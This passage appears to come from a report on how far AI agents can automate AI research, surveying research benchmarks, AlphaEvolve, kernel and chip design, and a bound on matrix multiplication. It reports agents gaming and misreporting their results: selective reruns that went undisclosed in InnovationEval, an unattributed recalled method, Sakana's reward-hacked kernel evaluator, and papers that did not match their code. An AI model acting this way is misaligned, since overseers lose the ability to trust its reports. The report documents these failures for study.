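Tuning a learning algorithm means changing its settings, such as how far each training step moves the weights, while inventing a new method means changing the algorithm itself, for example by redefining what counts as an error. Inventing methods matters more for recursive self-improvement because a better method can improve every later training run, whereas tuning usually has to be repeated for each new model.

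*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li et al., 2026) tests this ability on ten published research projects, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one graphics processor to improve the project's code, and it can check its ideas with a quick approximate test. A program then runs the finished code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent could not use. A score of 0 means the model learned nothing, 0.1 matches the project's original algorithm, and 1 is a perfect result.

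The average score over 290 attempts was 0.166, and in 124 of them the agent made the project worse. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average of the six models tested, at 0.250, which means it covered about a sixth of the distance from the original algorithm to perfection. Perfection here means answering every question correctly or predicting every word with certainty, which no human researcher could achieve either. The benchmark has no human score for comparison, so it doesn't measure how far the agents are behind people.

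Chi and colleagues also classified what each agent had changed. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning procedure alone and adjusted things like settings, model size or training length. These averaged 0.126, barely above the original algorithm's score. The 122 that changed how the model learns, or what it learns from, averaged 0.226. This gap may partly reflect differences between the agents that made each kind of change. As reasoning effort increased, the share of submissions that changed the learning procedure rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

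Letting an agent edit code freely doesn't guarantee new ideas. Chi and colleagues cite a study that compared Karpathy's autoresearch loop with two older automatic tuning programs. The agent could rewrite anything in the training file, but its edits behaved like tuning, and the older programs got better results. This supports the critics who told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, although the older programs could not have found the missing multiplier that his agent did.

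*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures agents against human methods. In each of its 140 tasks, drawn from 12 areas of machine learning, the agent has to improve a single component, such as an architecture block or a training objective. The agent gets working code for at least three strong human methods per task. The benchmark limits model size so that an agent cannot win by building a bigger model, and it tests every submission in at least three settings to check whether the improvement generalises.

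The best human methods averaged 42.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28.1 with its first attempt and 36.0 after up to three tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 34.9. Claude Opus 4.6 still beat the human methods in robotics, by 45.6 to 41.7, and in optimisation, by 50.1 to 41.3. But the agents could see the code of the human methods, so on average they would have scored higher by submitting the best of those methods unchanged.

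Experts who read the submissions found that most recombined parts of the human methods and presented the result as new. New mechanisms were rare, and the agents seldom explained why these should work. Weaker models scored better when told to tune a method than when told to invent one, while the two strongest models did about equally well either way.

Giving agents more freedom to experiment did not help much. In tasks on pretraining language models, agents normally had three full-size tests. Lyu and colleagues let them use the compute from two of those tests as they liked, on up to 20 smaller experiments. Human researchers often work this way. Only GPT-5.4 improved, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of compute and still did worse. Defenders of the idea of a software explosion expect artificial researchers to get around a shortage of compute by choosing small experiments well, which these models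 could not yet do.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues designed a test, which they call a shadow evaluation, that requires an agent to decide what would count as an answer. The benchmarks above don't require this. The agent receives the central question of a good unpublished research paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

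The tests used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether a language model's "personas", its stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into traits that researchers can measure and control by changing the model's weights. The other was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data and whose accuracy can fall without warning when new data differ from the examples it was given. The agent had to design an alarm that depended on how this type of model works and would go off only when accuracy had really fallen.

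Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. For each question, it had $3,000 to spend on model use, additional credit for graphics processors, and access to the web. It had five days per question, which the researchers later extended to six. It could hand work to other agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The authors rejected both of the agent's papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received a 2 ("Reject") and the TabPFN paper a 1 ("Strong Reject"). The highest mark either paper received was 3 out of 4, for the personas paper's originality. Both graders were confident in their verdicts.

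The agents could handle the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to step in only for practical matters such as a bug in the harness. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable, and both graders noticed that these ideas resembled their own early approaches.

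The agents failed at what came next, in five ways that Kirgis and colleagues identified from the logs.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what a publishable result needs | The agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial data |
| Uncreative responses to problems | When reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims |
| No return from dead ends | One agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried another, with over 100 hours left |
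| Poor awareness of time and money | Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent |
| Drifting from instructions | Both papers exceeded the page limit, and one agent ended a planned 42 hours of exploration after five |

These failures made each other worse. The agents began with their most ambitious idea, tested it too weakly to learn much, dropped it and moved on to something less interesting. In the TabPFN project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap".

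Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. An AI reviewer that reliably recognises good research would be very useful, because developers could use its verdicts to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer recognised that or would have rejected any paper.

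To check whether the harness was at fault, they repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. The new agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and having almost nothing left when it settled on an idea to test at scale. It did find real data in which conditions had changed, whereas the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. Otherwise, nearly all the failures recurred, and the paper again contributed nothing new.

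Two papers are a very small sample. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate was right, two independent attempts would both fail 49% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often agents would succeed on other questions. They are better evidence of why agents fail, because the papers were far below the standard and similar mistakes occurred with two models and two harnesses.

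The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced how they designed the test and read the logs. They published the reviews so that others can check the grading. They also acknowledge that AI development may depend less on answering open-ended questions like these than on improving well-defined scores, which agents do much better.

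*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with a less demanding set-up, found similar weaknesses. Three agents wrote 117 computer science papers on topics they chose themselves. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as typical human submissions to ICLR. Scores fell for all three agents when reviewers could also see the code and logs. The reported results or methods did not match the files in 77% of the papers by Kimi Code, the least reliable of the three, compared with 5% for Codex. But 41% of Codex's papers rested on too few experiments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. The AI Scientist's accepted paper only had to meet the lower standard of a workshop.

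### Rediscovering a training method

Shadow evaluations depend on human grades, but Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives an open-ended task a numerical score. An agent has to invent a training method, and the evaluation compares the resulting gain with that of a recent human method the model has never seen (summarised in Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

The human method is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, which trains a model to learn from its own mistakes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives one score for the whole attempt, which doesn't show where it went wrong. SDPO also uses feedback such as an error message. The model processes its attempt again with the feedback, which helps it predict what it should have written at each point. Training then moves the model towards making those predictions without the feedback.

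GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. They had to devise, implement and test post-training methods, with the goal of beating SDPO, a strong existing method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. It achieved only 15% when compared over similar training times and without the gain from improper reruns. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

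Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. When the models could not make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study had done the same. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both reports also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or already existed.

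Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their experiments, and the agents dropped attractive claims that the evidence didn't support. One possible reason is that agents in InnovationEval had to raise a number, while those in the shadow evaluations had to write a paper, and the lead agent was told to double-check its helpers' work. Unreliable reports reduce the value of automated research. If people have to check every result, their time limits the speed of the whole process, as in Amdahl's law.

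Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but didn't state in its report where the idea came from. Its score can't be compared with Sol's as a measure of invention, because GPT-6 Astra could recall a method instead of having to find one as Sol did.

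The newer models still provide useful evidence about how well agents can implement a known method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. In a separate trial, Fable 5 received the text of the paper and also fell short of the original result. A lack of ideas is therefore only part of the problem, since these models could not fully reproduce the gain from a method they knew. The perfect scores on CORE-Bench are compatible with this, because the agents there ran the original code, while here they had to write and debug the method themselves.

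InnovationEval sets a high bar because it compares agents with a single method, SDPO, which Epoch AI picked after it had succeeded. Many human attempts to invent a training method also fail, and most of those are never published, so a typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched SDPO either. The result for Fable 5 needs particular caution. Kirgis and colleagues left that model out of their experiments because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If the version Epoch AI tested had the same limits, its failure may understate what the underlying model can do.

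*ResearchGym*, a benchmark by Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), applies the same idea to five published papers. It keeps each paper's data, evaluation and comparison methods but removes its proposed method. An agent running on GPT-5 beat the comparison methods in one of 15 runs, by 11.5%, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Its faults resembled those in the shadow evaluations and included impatience, poor time management and overconfidence in weak hypotheses. But in one run, an agent outperformed the original solution from a 2025 spotlight paper at ICML, another leading conference.

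That result suggests that GPT-5 could sometimes make a discovery, but not reliably. Reliability may matter less to a company with plenty of compute. If one run in 15 produces a real advance, running 50 agents would yield about three. The company would then have to find those three among 50 reports, some of them misleading, which would be easy only with a trustworthy test. In *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026), agents also succeeded occasionally, beating the best published human result on four of 20 tasks.

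### Few tasks, small budgets and old models

People who expect rapid automation can reasonably question these results because the most open-ended tests use only one or two tasks, the agents get days where researchers had months, and the models are out of date soon after the results appear. The tests compare as follows.

| Test | Research tasks | Agent's budget per task | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
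| ResearchGym | 5 | Limited time and money | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| MLS-Bench | 140 | Up to three tests | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set |
| AI4AI-Bench | 10 | Four hours on one processor | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Shadow evaluations | 2 | Six days and $3,000, plus processors | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| InnovationEval | 1 | 3,000 processor-hours | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, then GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 |
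| FrontierML | 25 | 12 hours | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |

The small number of tasks is a weakness that is difficult to fix, because grading a shadow evaluation takes an expert days. Studies with automatic scores can be much larger. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), for example, covers 756 runs by seven models on 36 tasks. But in those tasks, such as speeding up a system or solving a puzzle, a person has already defined success.

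Extra reasoning seems to help these agents more than extra hardware, at least until they get better at deciding which experiments to run. Both agents in the main shadow evaluations had money left over, and the graders objected more to the choice of experiments than to their number. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues reran Codex on eight H100 processors instead of one weaker processor, its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. More reasoning did help in AI4AI-Bench and in the shadow evaluations, where pilot runs without it produced much worse papers.

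The strongest point in the reply is that the tested models are old. GPT-5, which did poorly on ResearchGym, was several generations old by the end of 2026. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than those from a year earlier. One model's results are therefore a poor predictor of the next model's, and even a correct finding that agents lack research judgment could soon be out of date.

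FrontierML comes closest to testing current models on open-ended work. The start-up Synthetic Sciences released it in November 2026, and Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports the results. Each agent gets a research problem, such as pretraining a language model without backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight should change. The agent has 12 hours, H100 processors and a library of papers and datasets. It isn't told how its work will be scored, so it has to devise its own measure of progress and judge how reliable that measure is. This makes the benchmark more like real research than benchmarks that supply a score.

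Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 0.523 on a normalised scale, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five models reached the benchmark's level for high performance on any of the 25 problems. The average is not the share of problems solved. It also doesn't show how fast models are improving, because the older models in the other tests did not attempt the same problems.

Measuring that improvement will be difficult. Researchers can give the same fixed-goal benchmark to every new model, but a test of discovery needs findings that the model hasn't seen. The SDPO paper appeared in January 2026, and by the autumn it was of little use for testing whether new models could invent the method. One of the two papers in the shadow evaluations is now public as well. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on a larger set of papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and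 Claude Fable 5, so they will need more authors willing to share unpublished work.

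## Computing that optimises itself, from code to chips

Agents perform best when a program can score the result, and code speed and circuit power use are easy to score. Engineers tried to make computers tune themselves long before models could write code. In October 2001, IBM's head of research, Paul Horn, warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. He proposed "autonomic computing", named after the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort.

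### IBM's autonomic computing

Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess, also of IBM, developed the idea in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). An administrator would state the goals, and the system would meet them by installing and connecting its own components (self-configuration), continually adjusting its settings to run better (self-optimisation), finding and repairing faults (self-healing), and defending itself against attacks and spreading failures (self-protection).

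A manager program attached to each component would repeat a cycle of monitoring, analysing, planning and acting. Suppose an online shop should answer every request within 0.2 seconds. The manager monitors response times and detects a rise to 0.5 seconds. It analyses the measurements and traces the delay to overloaded servers. It then plans a remedy, such as starting two more servers, and carries it out. In the next cycle, it checks whether the remedy worked.

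Data centres now do much of this, though rarely under IBM's name. Databases adjust their own memory use, cloud services add servers when demand rises, and Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines, restarts whatever crashes. At Google, a system called Autopilot sets the processor and memory limits of jobs. Krzysztof Rzadca and colleagues reported in *Autopilot* (2020) that jobs it managed left 23% of their allowance unused, compared with 46% for jobs configured by people. Autopilot's jobs accounted for over 48% of the resources in use across Google's machines.

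IBM's larger ambition, a system that needs only goals, remains unrealised. Engineers still choose what to measure, write the policies and repair unforeseen faults. This kind of manager can start two more servers, but it can't invent a better rule for dividing work among them.

### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving algorithms, can write such a rule. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what a user has to provide: a complete program, which may be crude, with markers around the parts that may change, and an evaluator that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

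1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from their code, their scores and any background the user has supplied.
3. A Gemini model proposes edits to the parent.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program, first on quick tests and then, if the scores are promising, on harder ones.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, where it may become a parent in a later round.

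The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a stronger one to produce fewer but better ones. Novikov and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. Results got worse when every prompt contained the same starting program, so that improvements could not accumulate, and when only a small model proposed the edits. The second finding matters for recursive self-improvement because it means that improving Gemini also improves AlphaEvolve.

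An earlier Google system, FunSearch, worked similarly but could change only one function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of samples from its model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples. It can also revise some of the instructions in its own prompts, but otherwise it improves only the program the user chose, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine edits its own harness.

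### Four changes to Google's computing

The first change concerned wasted capacity. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no further job fits and the idle processors are stranded. Google's scheduler, Borg, tries to place jobs so that this seldom happens. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule that scores each machine on which a job would fit. If c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory, then

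score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and, other things being equal, the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Take a job that needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5, and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free, m is only 0.1, and the score is −5.8. The job would use up half of the second machine's free processors but little of its memory, which might then be stranded. The last two terms of the rule penalise that imbalance.

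Google tested the rule in a simulator, using recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and then applied it to all its data centres. Later measurements showed that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. The rule had been running for over a year by the time of the first announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Google had also considered a neural network, but the rule performed better and engineers can read it.

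The second change was to a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on an AI chip. A chip's fast memory can't hold two large matrices at once, so a kernel that multiplies them has to cut them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on the chip. Engineers either run a search for each new shape, which interrupts their work, or write a general rule by hand. AlphaEvolve wrote such a rule using half of the shapes that Google's engineers had needed, and Google tested it on the other half. The kernel became 23% faster on average, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The work took days instead of several months of engineering, according to the white paper, or weeks, according to the announcement.

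The other two changes were to FlashAttention, a kernel for the attention mechanism, and to an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Google used different methods to make sure that the four new versions still gave correct results.

| Target | Published effect | Safeguard against errors |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rule | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable |
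| Matrix multiplication kernel | 23% faster, 1% off Gemini's training time | The rule changes the tiles, not the arithmetic |
| FlashAttention kernel | 32% faster | Tests on random inputs, then confirmation by human experts |
| TPU circuit | No figure for area or power | Formal checks and review by the chip's designers |

The circuit change is the least likely to have made a difference. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, but ordinary design software later found the same saving, so the finished chip might have been the same without AlphaEvolve's change.

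Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, but again gives no measurements for the chips. For software, the update reports that AlphaEvolve improved the way Google's Spanner database reorganises stored data, which reduced the amount written for each request by 20%. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, in two days instead of months.

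### What a faster kernel is worth

The kernel figures show Amdahl's law at work. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. If that saving cut total training time by 1%, the kernel had accounted for

0.01 / 0.187 = 0.053

or about 5% of the total. It now takes about 4.3% of the original time. Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore save only another 4.3%, and AlphaEvolve has already collected nearly a fifth of what this kernel could ever yield.

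Genewein and colleagues attribute most past gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that add up, and only a small part to breakthroughs such as the transformer. If each change cuts training time by 1%, it takes 69 changes to halve it. Keeping up a threefold gain each year takes about 110 changes, or one every three or four days.

Faster code alone can't supply that many. If AlphaEvolve made every part of Gemini's training 23% faster, training time would fall by 19%, and a second such speedup would be harder to find because the code would already be closer to the chip's limits. A threefold yearly gain has to come mainly from changes in what the chips compute, such as a better architecture or learning algorithm. Agents have so far been much less reliable at finding these changes.

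### AI-written kernels and compilers

Kernels need constant rewriting because each new chip and each new kind of model needs different ones, and few engineers are good at writing them. *Automating AI Research*, by the newsletter writer and Anthropic co-founder Clark, lists several efforts to automate the work. Meta uses language models to generate kernels for its own infrastructure, and other groups have done the same for Huawei's chips, which have much less example code. Clark adds that progress is hard to follow because no single benchmark dominates.

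One of the better-known benchmarks is *KernelBench* (2025), by Anne Ouyang, Simon Guo and colleagues at Stanford. It contains 250 tasks written with PyTorch, the standard software library for machine learning, and measures how often a model's kernel is both correct and faster than PyTorch's version. The best models at its release succeeded on fewer than 20% of the tasks. *CUDA Agent* (2026) described a model trained specifically to write kernels, which beat PyTorch's compiler on 92% of the tasks at the hardest of KernelBench's three levels.

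Anthropic measures a related skill by asking its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor, and Clark reports the average results.

| Model | Date | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 30 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 52 times |

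Anthropic expects a person to need four to eight hours to make the starting program four times faster. The program therefore has a lot of room for improvement, since nobody could speed up Google's production kernels that much in the same time. AlphaEvolve's 23% improvement was over a rule that experts had already tuned. The steep rise in Anthropic's scores is good evidence that models have become better at optimising code, but it doesn't predict how much they would save on code that specialists have worked on for years.

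Kernel writing has also produced one of the clearest cases of reward hacking. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which it said made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside users soon found that one kernel with a reported 150-fold speed-up was about three times slower than the original. The system had found a flaw in the evaluation code, which ran the original kernel first and could leave the correct answer in memory, so a new kernel could pass without doing the calculation. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem and revised its claims.

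A better test closes that loophole but not every other one. For example, AIDE²'s agents wrote some kernels that looked fast on their own but crashed or lost most of their speed-up in real training. A kernel can also gain speed by calculating less precisely, so when Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran AlphaEvolve on its Frontier supercomputer, the system checked each candidate against rules for numerical accuracy as well as timing it. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) includes the laboratory's account.

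Compilers, which translate the code people write into instructions for a chip, offer wider gains, because one better rule in a compiler improves every program it compiles. Programs that search for faster sequences of instructions date back to the 1980s, but those early programs tried changes systematically or at random, while AlphaEvolve can draw on what its model has learned about code. It sped up a single kernel, FlashAttention, by 32% by editing the compiler's intermediate output, in a format that people normally use only for debugging. More recently, according to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve's results suggested new strategies for the compiler itself, which reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%, though a smaller program isn't necessarily faster.

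### AI in chip design

Engineers describe a chip's logic in a language such as Verilog. Software then turns the description into a network of basic components, and other software arranges and wires these on the chip's surface. AlphaEvolve's circuit change belongs to the first stage. Google's AlphaChip works on the last, where it positions large blocks, mostly memory.

In a 2021 *Nature* paper, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described AlphaChip, a method in which a neural network places a chip's blocks one at a time. After the last block is placed, a program estimates how long and how crowded the wires will be, and this estimate is the score used in training. The network is trained on older chips before it starts on a new one. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that in less than six hours it produced layouts at least comparable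 to those of human experts.

Other chip designers questioned the result. Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and reported in 2023 that commercial software and simulated annealing, a search technique from the 1980s, often did better. Igor Markov, another specialist, argued that the *Nature* paper left out data and comparisons needed to support its claims. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Kahng's group had not first trained the system on older chips and had used far less computing power. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023, but after an investigation it let the paper stand and published an addendum.

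The reply gives good reasons why the rebuilt version might have performed badly. It doesn't settle whether AlphaChip beats the best alternatives given equal computing time, because the strongest evidence comes from Google's own chips, whose designs are secret. Google says AlphaChip has laid out a larger part of each new TPU. Engineers probably wouldn't keep using a tool that made their chips worse, so AlphaChip is probably at least competitive when Google uses it.

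Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which intends to automate chip design from start to finish, so that better AI produces better chips, which in turn improve AI. In January 2026, the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. These figures reflect investors' expectations and are weak evidence of how far the technology has come.

A few small processors show that AI can design most of a working chip. At New York University in 2023, researchers had GPT-4 write the Verilog for a simple 8-bit processor in conversation with an engineer, and a factory made it. In the same year, Shuyao Cheng and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences described a larger processor in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design*. Their program worked out its logic in under five hours from examples of correct inputs and outputs. The finished chip runs Linux about as well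 as Intel's 1991 80486SX processor. Both chips are far simpler than a TPU, and in both projects people specified what the processor should do. For leading AI chips, the public evidence of AI design covers individual circuits and layouts, and even a perfect design still has to be manufactured.

### A floor for matrix multiplication

AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, so a faster way to multiply them seems an ideal target for self-improvement. The standard method needs about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found that two 2-by-2 matrices need only seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be repeatedly cut into quarters, and saving a multiplication at every level reduces the total to about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the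 lowest power of n that any method can approach.

| Method or bound | Exponent | Work when n doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 3 | 8 times |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times |
| Best known before autumn 2026 | 2.371 | 5.17 times |
| True value | 2.25 | 4.76 times |
| Value many researchers expected | 2 | 4 times |

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Researchers soon reached the same bound independently, and some of them turned it into explicit algorithms, including Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI released a second proof, which shows that the exponent can't be lower. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that any method of multiplying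 two n×n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted.

The proof works by contradiction. A method that beat 9/4 could repeatedly compress a certain kind of network until it was smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI has formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

However capable AI becomes, it will never find a general method for multiplying tables with an exponent below 2.25. Ideas for lowering the exponent therefore run out completely, whereas growth models usually assume that ideas get gradually harder to find. The theorem covers only exact multiplication of arbitrary tables, so researchers can still avoid the limit by accepting approximate answers, using tables that consist mostly of zeros, or designing models that need fewer multiplications.

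The new exponent won't speed up any real computer either. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, constructs an algorithm that makes the reason visible. It begins with a trick that obtains c + 2 products of polynomials from c multiplications, at the price of slightly longer inputs and one incomplete product. Applying the trick over and over gives a method for matrices, with an exponent as close as one likes to

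(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 2, this equals 3, no better than the standard method. It takes c = 10 to narrowly beat the old record, with 2.367, and c = 100 to reach 2.261. But as c grows, each use of the trick saves a smaller fraction, so the algorithm must apply it many more times before the savings exceed the overhead. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that its fixed overhead is so large that it would save time only for matrices far larger than any computer could hold.

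At practical sizes, the lower bound is also far below what the best known methods achieve. For multiplying two 4-by-4 tables, the theorem guarantees only that at least 12 multiplications are necessary. Strassen's method uses 49, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve found a method that uses 48 for tables of complex numbers. Better methods may exist at such sizes, but fewer multiplications don't always save time. AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup of Gemini's kernel came from better tile sizes and didn't change the arithmetic.

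A method that does far more multiplications can sometimes be faster. Many scientific simulations need numbers stored in 64 bits, while AI chips devote most of their circuits to numbers of 8 bits or fewer. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (Mazumder, Calotoiu and Hoefler, 2026) uses remainders to replace one 64-bit matrix multiplication with many low-precision ones. To multiply 17 by 23 this way, a computer divides both by 7, 8 and 9 and keeps only the remainders, which are 3 and 2 for 7, 1 and 7 for 8, and 8 and 5 for 9. It then multiplies each pair, which involves only small numbers, and takes remainders again to get 6, 7 and 4. The only positive whole number below 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 that leaves those three remainders is 391, which is the answer.

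For 64-bit matrices, the method takes about 16 multiplications with 8-bit integers, or 59 with 4-bit numbers. On Nvidia's B300, an AI chip with very little 64-bit hardware, the 4-bit version still ran up to 83 times faster than the chip's own 64-bit arithmetic. Mazumder and colleagues found their schemes with an exact search rather than a language model. The search also showed that, for matrices of a given size and within a stated range of divisors, no 4-bit scheme of this type can use fewer than 59 multiplications. An AI system would have to search outside that family of methods to find a scheme that uses fewer.

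### How close self-tuning is to ubiquitous

In some descriptions of the period before a singularity, self-optimising computing is everywhere. In large data centres, systems that adjust settings are already almost that widespread, but systems that write new code or design hardware are not.

| What changes | Where it is in regular use | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, such as memory limits and the number of servers | Large data centres and cloud services | Goals and limits, but not each adjustment |
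| Scheduling rules, kernels and compiler rules | Google, Meta and some AlphaEvolve customers | The target, the evaluator and usually the release |
| Parts of AI chips | Google's TPUs | The specification and the final design |
| Whole processors | None of the examples above, which are demonstrations | The specification |

Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve. The customer must still provide a starting program and an evaluator for each problem, so access doesn't make a company's computing self-optimising. Dmitrii Batkovich of the software company JetBrains, an early user, says that "engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". AlphaEvolve improves programs against a fixed evaluator, an approach that Chen and colleagues call industrial practice.

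The reported gains outside Google are often larger than those inside it. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to try nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, who work at Google, collected these accounts from customers for a product announcement, where Google had no reason to include failed projects. Larger gains are still plausible, since few companies have tuned their code as thoroughly as Google. Some of the early benefit from spreading such tools will therefore be one-time gains as companies catch up.

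Gains in separate parts of a system multiply. If Google's training runs benefited fully from both the scheduling rule and the faster kernel, the same machines would do 1.007/0.99 = 1.017 times as much training. Computing per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year, so this gain equals roughly two weeks of ordinary hardware progress. Google has since made further changes, but it hasn't published their combined effect on training.

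Opportunities to optimise also return when the hardware changes. A kernel tuned for one chip may be badly tuned for the next, and a method that needs 59 multiplications instead of one makes sense only on a chip like the B300. AI can shorten each round of retuning from months to days, so new chips reach full speed sooner. But much of this work recovers performance lost when the hardware changed, so the savings from successive rounds can't simply be multiplied.

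Gains compound in the sense that Good's argument requires only if they make the optimiser better at finding further gains. This could happen because AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training and a stronger Gemini improves AlphaEvolve. In 2025, Novikov and colleagues described the gains as moderate and said the feedback loop takes months. They suggested a more direct route, in which the next Gemini would learn from the solutions AlphaEvolve finds, so that it could produce work of that quality without the long search. This could make the next model a better optimiser, while a 1% saving in training time only makes it slightly cheaper to train.

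## Automated laboratories and chip factories

Google can run a new scheduling rule in its data centres soon after the rule passes its tests. A new material or chip takes longer because someone has to make and measure it first, which can take from days to years. AI research avoids most of this delay because its experiments run on computers, but those computers depend on chip factories and power stations. Physical experiments also still limit how fast medicine, materials and energy advance.

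### How a self-driving laboratory works

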